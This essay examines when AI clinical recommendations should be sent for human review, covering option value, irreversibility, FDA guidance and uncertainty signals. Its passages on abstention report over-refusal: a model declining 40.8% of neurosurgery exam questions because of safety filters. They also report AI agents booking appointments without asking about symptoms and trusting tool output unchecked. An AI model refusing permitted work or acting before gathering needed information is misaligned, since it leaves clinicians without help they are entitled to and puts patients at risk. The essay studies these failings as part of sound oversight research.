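Premise 3 is easy to take for granted. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponing a decision is valuable only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and is still free to act on it. For instance, rechecking the chemotherapy dose against last week's creatinine adds a delay but very little information.

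Because of Premise 4, the argument does not rule out irreversible treatment. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes the 1974 paper to argue that an irreversible action can still be the right one. Irreversibility lowers the net benefit of acting now, and the decision maker then weighs that benefit against the costs as usual.

Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. A clinician makes the same mistake by reasoning that, because an AI draft is probably right and treatment is worthwhile on average, there is no reason to wait.

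### A worked example

Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment for a disease that the patient has with probability 0.7. Treating is worth +10 if the disease is present and −20 if it is absent, and not treating is worth 0. The units are arbitrary. Treating now is worth, on average,

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = +1

This is better than nothing, so a clinician who looks only at averages would treat. But suppose that a review would settle whether the disease is present, and that the delay costs 0.5. The clinician would then treat only the patients who have the disease:

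0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.5 = 6.5

Reviewing first therefore gains 5.5. In Fisher's terms, the option value is the average value of the best choice after learning the truth, minus the value of the best choice based on today's averages. Here that is 7 − 1 = 6, and subtracting the 0.5 lost to delay leaves 5.5.

Now suppose the clinician can stop the treatment early if the disease turns out to be absent, so the patient loses 2 instead of 20. Treating now is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, so the advantage of reviewing first almost disappears.

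| | Treat now | Review first | Gain from review | Delay cost above which review stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 1.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Can be stopped early | 6.4 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The last column follows a simple rule. When treating now is better than not treating at all, a conclusive review is worth the wait as long as

delay cost < chance that the treatment is wrong × loss that would remain

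With these numbers, the limits are 0.3 × 20 = 6 and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If each minute of delay caused 0.1 units of harm, a reviewer would have up to an hour for the irreversible treatment and six minutes for the one that can be stopped. Greater certainty also shortens the time available. If the probability of disease rose above 97.5%, a delay that caused 0.5 units of harm would no longer be worthwhile, even for the irreversible treatment.

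The example overstates the benefit of review because it assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer caught only half of the wrong treatments and never rejected a right one, the gain in the irreversible case would fall from 5.5 to 2.5.

It also favors the reversible treatment, because it assumes that somebody will notice the error and stop. If the chance of that were only even, the average loss from a wrong treatment would be 11, treating now would be worth 3.7, and reviewing first would gain 2.8. So a hospital that skips the advance check because a treatment is reversible needs to make sure that someone checks later.

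Hospitals rarely know these numbers, so the example is more useful for comparing cases than for calculating a cut-off. Fisher and Hanemann stress that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured decision analysis and isn't a separate benefit to add to one. A hospital that had already calculated the value of waiting, as above, would therefore count irreversibility twice if it also added points for it to the case's score.

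### Watchful waiting

Health economists have applied the same reasoning to watchful waiting, in which doctors monitor a patient and hold off treatment. Driffield and Smith (2007), in *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting*, illustrate it with abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. In their model, the patient's state can improve, worsen or stay the same at each check-up. Driffield and Smith work backwards from the last check-up, comparing the value of treating at each point with the value of keeping the option open. In the model, discharge is best when the expected net benefit of treatment is very low, immediate treatment when it is high, and further monitoring when it is in between.

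Triggering a review is most useful when the decision could plausibly go either way. If a recommendation is clearly right or clearly wrong, a review is unlikely to change the decision.

*Watchfully waiting* (Meyer and Rees, 2012) modelled when best to intervene in a patient whose health changes randomly and who may recover without treatment. In most cases, greater uncertainty about the patient's course made waiting more attractive, but this may not hold if the patient's health tends to improve.

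Both papers are theoretical, and neither is about AI. In watchful waiting, the doctor learns from how the disease develops, whereas a second reviewer often works from the same record as the first clinician. The analogy is therefore strongest when the review adds something new, such as a repeat test, a fresh examination or a specialist's knowledge.

Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of offshore oil, where drilling exploratory wells may be the only way to find out whether a field is commercially viable. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development, but the amount it supports depends on how much the developer has to build to get the information. A trial of treatment is a medical parallel. If a low starting dose would show whether the patient responds, the clinician has a reason to give that dose,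 but not to begin the full course without review.

### When waiting does the damage

The main objection to this argument is that inaction can also be irreversible. A forest left standing can still be cut down next year, but a patient with a stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs) may lose the chance of a good recovery during the review. Premise 2, that waiting keeps both choices available, is false in these cases.

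I think the model survives this objection, but the recommendation to wait may not.

The calculation includes the harm caused by waiting. In the irreversible example, treating now becomes the better choice only if delay would reduce the expected benefit of 7 by more than 6, or about 86%. For the treatment that can be stopped early, a loss of about 9% is enough.

This fits how the two emergencies differ. Doctors can start antibiotics for suspected sepsis and stop them if the tests come back clear, so even a short wait for review is hard to justify. A clot-dissolving drug for a stroke can cause bleeding in the brain that no one can reverse, so there is more to gain from checking first, although each minute of checking also costs more. (The percentages come from the invented numbers above and are not estimates for either disease.)

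The objection also changes which recommendations should trigger review. AI advice against urgent treatment can lead to irreversible harm, even though nobody does anything to the patient. Pan and colleagues account for this by putting withholding urgent care in tier 0, alongside chemotherapy dosing. A trigger based only on drugs and procedures would miss such advice.

Time-critical decisions therefore call for stricter review but leave less time for it. The clinician may have no second chance to correct a mistake, and people under time pressure may rely more on the AI. The FDA states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user doesn't have time to consider other information adequately. It cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings for this, so the claim is plausible but has little support for clinicians using current AI.

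Pan and colleagues combine irreversibility and time criticality in one dimension, which hides the conflict between them. If a hospital scored each from 0 to 3 and added the scores, a stroke drug could score 6 and go to the slowest form of review. A better approach would let severity and irreversibility determine how much checking a recommendation needs, and let time criticality determine how much of it must happen before anyone acts.

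### Rapid confirmation and review afterwards

Pan and colleagues propose two pathways for urgent cases. When there is a little time, the review may be a "rapid, role-explicit confirmation". When there is none, the clinician acts immediately and a documented review follows.

They don't say what rapid confirmation involves, but the phrase suggests that each person confirms one assigned item instead of everyone glancing over the whole plan. For a stroke drug, the nurse might confirm the patient's identity and weight, the pharmacist the dose, and the physician the time of onset and the absence of recent bleeding. The software would record each person's input and the physician's attestation in the audit log. This takes less time than a full second review, but it can miss errors that nobody was assigned to check for, such as a wrong diagnosis.

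A hospital could also do part of the review before the emergency, for example by agreeing on a list of contraindications for each urgent drug. The bedside team would then only have to check the patient against the list.

The value of acting first and reviewing later depends on whether the harm is reversible. If the treatment can be stopped, a prompt review can still protect the patient, which is why treating now was worth 6.4 in the example. If it can't be stopped, the review may help future patients but comes too late for this one. The retrospective review of a reversible treatment therefore needs a deadline that falls while stopping can still limit the harm. A monthly audit meeting would be too late for a patient taking the wrong antibiotic today.

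Pan and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may overuse, underuse or inconsistently apply emergency overrides, which bypass the safeguard rather than the AI's recommendation. They ask for explicit criteria and a review process. Overuse seems more likely on a busy ward, where declaring an emergency would be the quickest way past a slow reviewer. Underuse could be more dangerous, because a clinician who fears the later review may wait for permission while the patient deteriorates. Pan and colleagues have not tested either possibility.

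### Time-critical software under the FDA guidance

Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive tasks remains a device subject to the agency's oversight. Software can fall outside the device definition only if clinicians can independently review its recommendations, and the FDA considers them unlikely to have enough time to do so in these tasks. The guidance is non-binding and does not forbid hospitals from using such software.

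The reasoning has changed slightly since the previous version, from 2022. Under that version, the National Law Review explains, time-critical software also automatically failed a separate condition, that the software must support the clinician's decision or provide recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), an FDA presentation from March, confirms that the agency no longer considers time criticality under that condition but still considers it under independent review. The practical effect looks small, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, likewise concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

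The change matters most for software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and it meets all the other conditions. Time-critical software can't use this exemption. Faruq and Deoras give three pairs of examples in which urgency makes the difference:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | The FDA keeps oversight because the decision is time-critical |
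|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicting the risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommending a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommending one for acute back pain after trauma or in another emergency |
| Estimating the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation |

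The FDA also still classes alarms for stroke or sepsis as devices, along with software that advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. In effect, the FDA continues to oversee software when the clinician has too little time to check its recommendation.

The FDA's distinction between software that is a medical device and software that isn't depends on urgency rather than on whether harm can be undone. One of its examples of software that can fall outside the device definition produces a prioritised list of chemotherapy drugs, a use the agency describes as not time-critical. The example concerns the choice of drug, not the dose, but a wrong choice could also do permanent harm. A hospital therefore can't assume that an exempt tool's recommendations are safe to act on without a second review.

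The guidance also doesn't specify how many minutes or hours make a decision time-critical. It even counts software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, though the clinician might have longer to act than in a stroke. A hospital that wants a time-criticality trigger has to choose its own cut-off, perhaps by asking whether the fastest available reviewer could answer before the delay appreciably harms the patient.

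## Uncertainty: low confidence, missing data and unfamiliar patients

A hospital can decide in advance that chemotherapy doses are dangerous and hard to undo, but software has to estimate the uncertainty of each recommendation separately, because that uncertainty depends on the patient's data and on the particular draft.

The word also covers at least four different problems:

| Problem | In the chemotherapy case | Signal that can detect it | Likely remedy |
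|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer is doubtful | The drafted dose changes from one run to the next | Stated confidence, or agreement across repeated answers | An independent calculation |
| Data are missing or out of date | There is no creatinine result since last week | A check that each required result is present and recent | A new blood test |
| The patient is unfamiliar | The patient is on dialysis, and nobody in the validation group was | A measure of distance from past patients | A specialist who works without the draft |
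| The source is weak or untraceable | The draft relies on a dosing rule that nobody can find in the protocol | A check of each claim against its source | Reading the current protocol |

A signal for one problem can easily miss another. If the creatinine result is missing, a model may still recommend the same dose on every run, so the runs agree perfectly even though the dose is a guess. With a single combined score, the reviewer also couldn't tell whether to order a blood test or check the protocol.

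Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026), in *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*, treated two of these problems separately in a system that flags possible early HIV infection. Each note has to pass two checks. The first looks for ambiguous notes, which could reasonably point either way. The second measures how far a note is from the examples the system learned from, and blocks classification if the distance is too great. They found that standard uncertainty measures could handle only a small share of notes under strict reliability requirements.

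Problems with sources need separate checks. Duke University's record-search tool Scout, described in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), links every claim in an answer to the place in the patient's record that supports it. A missing link would be a simple trigger for stricter review. But a working link only shows where a claim came from, and the linked note may be wrong or old.

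*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) checks answers claim by claim against European cardiology guidelines. These guidelines change every few years, so what a model learned in training is often out of date. A mismatch is a good reason to open the guideline, but it is weak evidence that the AI is wrong, because it can also come from an error in the checking software or from a different version of the guideline. Counting citations can't replace this check, because several publications may come from the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that language models give such publications too much weight, as if they were independent evidence.

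AI models can also drop a clinician's doubt before any of these checks run. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites a study in which models preserved the diagnostic uncertainty of the source text in under half of cases. If a radiologist's "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia" in an AI summary, a second system that reads only the summary cannot detect the radiologist's doubt.

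### How software puts a number on doubt

The simplest method is to have the model rate its confidence in each recommendation from 0 to 1. If the model is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 recommendations rated 0.9 are right. A review trigger also needs wrong recommendations to score lower than right ones. A system that is right 84% of the time and always reports 0.84 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't show which recommendations to check.

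Stated confidence tends to cluster at the top of the scale. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, asked Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to rate its confidence in its diagnoses. It gave more than 60% of cases a score of either 1.0 or 0.95. When a cut-off falls among tied cases, which of them are accepted is arbitrary. A hospital that wanted 98% of accepted diagnoses to be right could accept anywhere from 40% to 60% of cases, depending on how the software broke the ties.

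Software can also read the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment as it wrote the diagnosis. Qiu and colleagues took the geometric mean of these probabilities, so three fragments with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would score the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. This doesn't require running the model again, but the score largely measures how predictable the wording is, so a wrong diagnosis can score well if it is common and phrased in a standard way.

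Asking the same question several times gives a more useful signal. If four of five runs recommend a reduced dose, agreement is 80%. Repeating the question would have exposed the unstable antibiotic doses in Hambrick and colleagues' test. This check takes five runs instead of one.

Semantic entropy refines the idea. The software groups the answers by meaning, so that "hold the drug" and "do not give today's infusion" count as the same answer, and then calculates

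H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. Suppose instead that six of ten runs recommend a reduced dose. If the other four all recommend the full dose, H is 0.67. If they recommend four different things, H is 1.23, although agreement is 60% both times. Entropy therefore separates a dispute between two options from general confusion. It depends on the grouping, and software that groups sentences by similarity could put "75 mg" and "750 mg" together, which would hide exactly the disagreement that matters.

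Conformal prediction takes a different approach and uses past cases to decide how much doubt is too much. A simple version for diagnosis works like this:

1. Run the model on 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses.
2. For each patient, subtract the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the truth looked strange to the model.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the limit. Suppose it is 0.7.
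4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose result is 0.7 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3.

Over many patients, the list will contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. (In general, with n past cases and a tolerated miss rate α, the limit is the result at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) A case is flagged for review unless its list has exactly one entry. A patient with appendicitis scored at 0.85 has one entry and is not flagged. A patient with appendicitis at 0.45 and diverticulitis at 0.40 has two entries and is flagged, as is a patient with four diagnoses at 0.25 each, whose list is empty.

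The 90% figure holds only if new patients resemble past ones, so it offers the least protection to unfamiliar patients. It is also an average over all patients, so the diagnosis may be right less than 90% of the time among patients with a single entry, whom the trigger would let through.

### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, the system handles a case only if its confidence is above a threshold, and a person handles the rest. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argued for this in medical machine learning before today's language models existed. Raising the threshold lets fewer errors through but sends clinicians more cases, many of which the system would have handled correctly.

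*CURA* (2026) shows the trade-off for models that predict a patient's risk from text, plotting the share of patients the model handles alone against the number of bad outcomes it misses per 1,000 of those patients. Training the model to give better uncertainty estimates reduced the misses at most levels of automation. The dangerous cases are high-risk patients whom the model confidently labels as safe, because it still handles them alone even when the threshold is strict.

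Qiu and colleagues tested selective prediction with a score that ignores the model's answer. In most of their tests, Qwen3.5-4B questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The same model then receives only the collected evidence, without the diagnosis or reasoning, and rates whether that evidence is sufficient to support a diagnosis on a five-level scale from "not sufficient at all" (0) to "fully sufficient" (1).

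The software calculates the score from the probability the model assigns to each level, not from a written answer. It corrects for any bias in the model's probabilities when the input is blank, then takes the weighted average of the levels. If the probability is split evenly between 0.75 and 1, the score is 0.875. In the main test, all 551 cases received different scores. If the reasoning weren't hidden, a fluent but mistaken argument could raise the score.

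The software always accepted the higher-scoring half of the cases and sent the other half to a clinician. Sending a random half would have captured about 50% of the errors. The capture rates below are calculated from the published counts.

| Test set | Right before selection | Right among accepted half | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common acute conditions (551 cases) | 84.0% | 98.9% | 97% |
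| Acute abdominal pain (599) | 81.5% | 96.7% | 91% |
| Mixed cases from nine specialty groups (274) | 48.2% | 55.5% | 57% |
| Liver cancer type, full records (181) | 92.3% | 98.9% | 93% |
| The same, without radiologists' conclusions | 86.2% | 94.5% | 80% |
| The same, without any imaging | 79.0% | 84.6% | 63% |

For the seven acute conditions, the accepted half contained only three wrong diagnoses. About 31% of the escalated cases had wrong diagnoses, which is a good yield for a reviewer. Agreement across five runs did equally well but needed five consultations per case, while word probability reached only 89.8%. A slightly looser cut-off would have accepted about 60% of cases, with 98% of them diagnosed correctly.

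On the mixed cases, the capture rate was 57%, hardly better than chance, and using five runs did not solve the problem. With the same scoring model and a larger diagnosing model, the accepted half was right 81% of the time, and 86% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A score that works well on common emergencies may therefore be nearly useless in another department, so a hospital has to test it on its own cases.

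Qiu and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The hospital fixes the share of cases to accept, usually half, and tests the rule on a sample of its own past cases. The rule passes only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for accuracy among accepted cases is at least 95%. With 150 accepted cases, this allows at most three errors. If the rule fails using a single run, the hospital tries agreement across five runs. If that also fails, clinicians review every case.

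In 200 simulated launches per test set, the abdominal pain cases usually needed the five runs, and the mixed cases never passed, even with a 90% target. At most 3.5% of launches passed and then missed their target. Stricter targets soon become impractical. At 98%, a single error in 150 cases is enough to fail, and clinicians ended up reviewing every case in more than 85% of launches on the two easier test sets.

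All of this was retrospective, most of it used simulated patients, and nobody measured how long the clinicians' reviews would take. The same small model also graded the diagnoses as right or wrong, although a larger model gave the same grades for 99% of the acute cases. Accepted cases in this protocol skip the clinician entirely, whereas Pan and colleagues would still require a physician's signature.

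### Combining several signals

SCOUT (Scalable Clinical Oversight via Uncertainty Triangulation), which is unrelated to Duke's Scout, checks whether different models disagree, whether one model's answers vary when asked the same question again, and whether a critique of the model's reasoning finds faults. If the combined uncertainty is low, the system accepts the AI's diagnosis without physician review. Otherwise, a physician sees the case, the model's reasoning and the check results.

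Syfrah (2026) reproduces the registration of a randomised crossover trial in which seven cardiologists at Fuwai Hospital were to classify types of coronary heart disease using diagnoses from DeepSeek-V3.1. They would review all 54 cases in one set, with the AI's predictions and reasoning in view, and only the uncertain cases in another set of 56. The main outcome is review time per case, and diagnostic accuracy is a secondary outcome. The registration was last updated in February 2026 and contains no results.

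Skipping some of the cases will almost certainly save physicians time, so accuracy is the more interesting outcome. The trial looks too small to settle it. Even if the system accepted all 56 cases and every diagnosis was right, the true error rate could still be about 5%.

There is some reason to use more than one signal of uncertainty. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) compared a language model's own hedging with a separate statistical measure of ambiguity in screening research papers, a task far from patient care. The two were not correlated, which suggests that they detect different difficulties. But when the software sent the hedged papers, about 22% of the total, back to the model with extra context, the model changed none of its decisions, so asking the same model again is a poor substitute for a second reviewer.

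Self-critique has a similar weakness. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) asked models to give deliberately incomplete reasoning for a correct answer and then judge whether it was complete. GPT-5.1 flagged the gap in a triage decision in one example, but GPT-5 did not identify its reasoning as incomplete in another. These are single examples, but they show that a self-critique that finds no problems doesn't prove a recommendation is sound.

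### COMPOSER and the indeterminate patient

Hospitals have already used one system that labels unfamiliar patients. COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, is a deep-learning model (not a language model) that predicts sepsis from routine data such as vital signs and laboratory results. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it uses conformal prediction. Before calculating a risk, COMPOSER compares the patient's data with two stored sets of past examples, one with sepsis and one without. If the data don't match well enough, because the patient is unusual or too many results are missing, it labels the case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction.

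The sepsis model was developed and tested on data from 515,720 patients in two health systems. It labelled roughly 20% of prediction windows indeterminate in patients without sepsis and 8% in patients with it. False alarms fell by 77% to 85% compared with baseline models. The danger is that a septic patient stays indeterminate throughout, but this was rare. In the median cohort, the model labelled every relevant window indeterminate for 1.1% of septic patients.

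COMPOSER uses the "indeterminate" label mainly to avoid false alarms, which is nearly the opposite of using it to trigger verification. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how a clinician should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by the reason for the label and attaching an action to each reason, such as ordering the missing tests. Without an action, a nurse could take the absence of an alarm as reassurance for indeterminate and low-risk patients alike.

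*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that does respond to one kind of uncertainty. When the risk score falls in a range where alarms are seldom right, a tool based on a language model assesses 19 possible conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it.

The original model also has outcome data, which is unusual. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments, 5,065 before the model's launch and 1,152 in the five months after it. The alerts went to nurses, who said in more than half of cases that they would notify a physician immediately.

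| | Before launch | Expected after, without COMPOSER | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

Boussina and colleagues estimate that COMPOSER lowered mortality by 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5). Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimate comes from a statistical model of earlier trends and patient characteristics, which predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alerts. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on this predicted rise. The prediction may well be right, but nobody can check it, because both departments introduced the alerts and there was no comparison group from the same months.

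A before-and-after study can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes at the time. The researchers know of no other improvement project in that period, but the launch may have made staff more alert to sepsis for a while, and five months is too short to see whether that fades. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The study did not look at patients without sepsis, who may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

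The study evaluated the whole alert system, so it also doesn't show whether the indeterminate label itself saved lives, which is the evidence needed to support using it as a verification trigger. Testing that would require comparing COMPOSER with and without the label.

### When a result is missing

Missing data, such as the missing creatinine, is the easiest kind of uncertainty to detect because ordinary software can do it without AI. The hospital lists the results that each type of recommendation needs and the maximum age of each result. The software then escalates the chemotherapy draft if there is no creatinine result from, say, the last 48 hours. Without an age limit, last week's result would satisfy the rule.

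Relying on the language model to point out the gap is much riskier. In *The value of doubt*, Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) comment that models often fail to recognise when clinical data are too limited for a definite diagnosis, and discuss ConfiDx, a model that other researchers trained to recognise this. Standard tests rarely expose the problem. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* reports that earlier benchmarks of guideline-based reasoning supply all the necessary information, so a definite answer always exists. Its own benchmark adds an "undeterminable" category.

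*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) used a harsher test. It deleted the correct option from standard multiple-choice questions and added "I abstain", with a warning that the decision had clinical consequences. Leading models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and left only the options. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that an explicit option to abstain improved safety more than larger models or more elaborate prompts, which helped little. The two papers suggest that a hospital should always offer the model an "insufficient information" answer but should not expect the model to choose it reliably.

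*PSEBench* (2026) is closer to a hospital record than exam questions are, because it tests models on deciding from incident descriptions whether a patient-safety event is reportable under a written policy. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, was right on 97.8% of complete cases but 66.5% of uncertain ones. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, scored 52.9% and 1.9% respectively. Models tended to answer "reportable" when they should have withheld a verdict.

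The benchmark also includes 1,362 cases with missing facts and measures how often a model fails to ask for them. The paper's explanation for the poor results is that medical fine-tuning may reward confident one-step answers over questions. GPT-5.5 escalated 79.7% of the ambiguous events that called for escalation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro escalated 74.0%. At that rate, if a hospital relied on GPT-5.5 to escalate its own doubtful cases, the model would fail to escalate about one in five, though newer models may do better.

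AI agents that act on a patient's behalf can also fail by acting before they gather missing information. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 1,200 simulated conversations in which a patient wants something done, such as booking an appointment. The model has access to the patient's record and can use scheduling and prescription tools. A panel of AI judges scored whether the model assessed urgency properly, and pass rates ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. Agents often booked what the patient asked for without asking about symptoms, although they could have asked. On clinical safety and correct use of the tools, the strongest models failed in only 1% to 3% of cases, sometimes because they trusted a tool's output without verifying it.

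Software built for incomplete records can handle missing data better. *CRS-Triage* (2026) combines measurements with free text in emergency triage and estimates how reliable each is. Deleting half of the measurements or half of the text lowered the reliability estimates substantially, as it should. In another test, the main complaint in some records was replaced with another patient's. When an altered record was randomly paired with an intact one, the system rated the altered one as more contradictory about 80% of the time. Its uncertainty score was also higher for the wrong triage decision in about 80% of random pairs of one wrong and one right decision. The score is useful for ranking cases, but many wrong decisions would still fall below any reasonable threshold.

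The liver cancer records in Qiu and colleagues' study show that a score designed to detect missing data can still miss it. The rule accepted half of the patients, and none of the handful who lacked imaging or laboratory results were among them. But when the researchers removed the imaging from every record, the rule still accepted half, and wrong diagnoses among the accepted cases rose from 1 to 14. The score ranked patients against one another, so it couldn't detect a gap they all shared. This could happen in a hospital if the connection to the imaging archive failed overnight. Checking each record against a fixed list of required results would reveal the gap immediately.

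It is also unclear whether a model's confidence changes sensibly as results arrive. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* identifies this as a gap, since existing methods don't assess calibration as a patient's record grows. A hospital therefore has little evidence that an uncertainty score calculated at admission is still valid on the third day.

### Refusals are a different signal

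A model's refusal to answer is not always a sign of doubt. *When silence is safer*, a review of research on abstention in healthcare, notes that a model may withhold an answer either because confidence is low or because the information could cause harm. Most of the methods it covers use additional tools outside the model to decide when to withhold an answer, and it finds few tests in realistic medical situations.

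Only the first motive is evidence about whether a recommendation is likely to be wrong. Safety filters can cause many refusals of the second kind. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions During the Initial Claude Fable 5* cites a comparison in which one model declined 40.8% of 250 neurosurgery exam questions while another attempted all of them. It also describes how Claude Fable 5 passes requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when its filters associate them with biology or chemistry. The audit log should record such a switch, because the hospital may have calibrated its threshold on a different model from the one that answered.

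### When the model is wrong and nothing fires

Confident errors are the hardest to catch with this criterion, because the AI gives the same wrong answer on every run for an ordinary patient with a complete record.

Repeated runs catch some errors that look safe on a single run. In one of Qiu and colleagues' cases, a patient had gallstones with an inflamed gallbladder and atypical ultrasound findings. The first run diagnosed biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without the inflammation. The evidence was sufficient, so the case scored 0.853 and the software accepted it. The other four runs gave the right diagnosis, so comparing the five runs would have exposed the mistake.

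Agreement between runs does not reveal an error that the model repeats. In the liver cancer records with missing information, several patients received the same wrong diagnosis on repeated runs. Among the 225 mixed cases, the model was wrong on all five runs in 31, but in 23 of those it gave five different wrong diagnoses, which a trigger based on agreement would detect. *ALLMTS* (2026) ran 50 triage scenarios ten times each. A version that gave the model the relevant guideline was highly consistent, yet it got one scenario wrong on all ten runs, and more repetitions would only have made that answer look safer.

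I don't think better uncertainty scores can remove this problem, because a method that examines only the model's output can't distinguish a stable error from a stable right answer. Low uncertainty therefore shouldn't cancel a check that another criterion requires. A pharmacist still needs to check a chemotherapy dose even when the model's answers agree perfectly. For recommendations that meet no other criterion, the remaining protection is to have people recheck a random sample of the confident ones.

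## Conflict: when the AI disagrees with guidelines, the physician or the patient's goals

Comparing a recommendation with something outside the model can expose an error that the model repeats on every run. For their conflict trigger, Pan and colleagues compare the recommendation with clinical guidelines, the physician's judgement and the patient's documented goals. A mismatch means something different in each case, and a different person has to resolve it.

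Suppose a guideline recommends a blood thinner for a patient with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes), and the AI's draft leaves it out. The draft may be wrong, but if the patient had a brain bleed last month, a good specialist might leave the drug out too. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* that clinicians often have sound reasons to depart from standard pathways, including coexisting diseases, patient preferences and local constraints. A departure from a guideline therefore needs a reason, and the reviewer has to judge whether that reason is good enough.

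If the AI diagnoses a heart attack and the physician diagnoses heartburn, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement about treatment is weaker evidence of an error, because two antibiotics can both be reasonable choices for the same infection.

When an AI recommendation conflicts with the patient's goals, the question is who has the authority to decide, not whether the AI is accurate. Suppose a man with advanced cancer wants to spend his remaining time at home, and the AI recommends another course of chemotherapy that would probably prolong his life by a few weeks. Even if a second oncologist confirms the survival estimate, that does not settle whether he should have the treatment. For decisions that depend on values, Pan and colleagues give the patient the final say and require the physician to explain the options.

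The patient's authority doesn't extend to technical disputes. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that it is unreasonable to ask patients to settle a disagreement between a physician and an AI system if they can't assess either. The man with cancer can decide whether a few more weeks are worth the treatment, but he can't be expected to work out which dose is correct.

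### The rule of disagreement

The best-known argument for sending AI–physician conflicts to a second person comes from two ethicists, Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

1. Two physicians who assess the same evidence are peers, so their opinions carry equal weight.
2. If the second physician disagrees, the physician in charge has to justify the final diagnosis. If the second physician agrees, no such burden arises.
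3. Physicians can meet this burden by exchanging reasons.
4. An AI system can't exchange reasons in the same way, so the physician can't properly justify either following or rejecting it.
5. Doing without AI would mean accepting less accurate diagnoses.
6. **So:** the AI may provide the second opinion, but if it contradicts the physician, another physician should give one as well.

Kempt and Nagel require no further step if the AI agrees with the physician. They also tolerate small differences, since their rule applies when the AI deviates "too far" from the first opinion. A hospital would have to define "too far", perhaps by whether the two diagnoses lead to different treatment.

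Premise 4 looks weaker than it did in 2021 because language models now explain their answers in fluent prose, though the reasons they state may not be what produced those answers. Exchanging reasons with a model is useful only if better arguments are more likely than worse ones to change its answer.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, dispute Premise 2. Two physicians can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, so agreement needs justification too. They conclude that the rule would have to require another physician's opinion even when the AI agrees, which would cancel the time saved by using AI. They are probably right about the premise, but their conclusion seems too strong. A physician can often justify an agreement alone by checking which findings support the diagnosis. A hospital could also have colleagues recheck a random sample of agreements.

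*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* notes that the second-physician review required by the original rule is resource-intensive and may add subjectivity of its own. Physicians still seem to accept the idea in principle. In the survey *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, 53% of 162 respondents said they would request a third opinion if a physician and an equally accurate AI disagreed, and 44% would favour the physician. If the AI were more accurate, 68% would want a third opinion and only 11% would side with the AI. The question was hypothetical, so the answers don't show what physicians would do on a busy ward.

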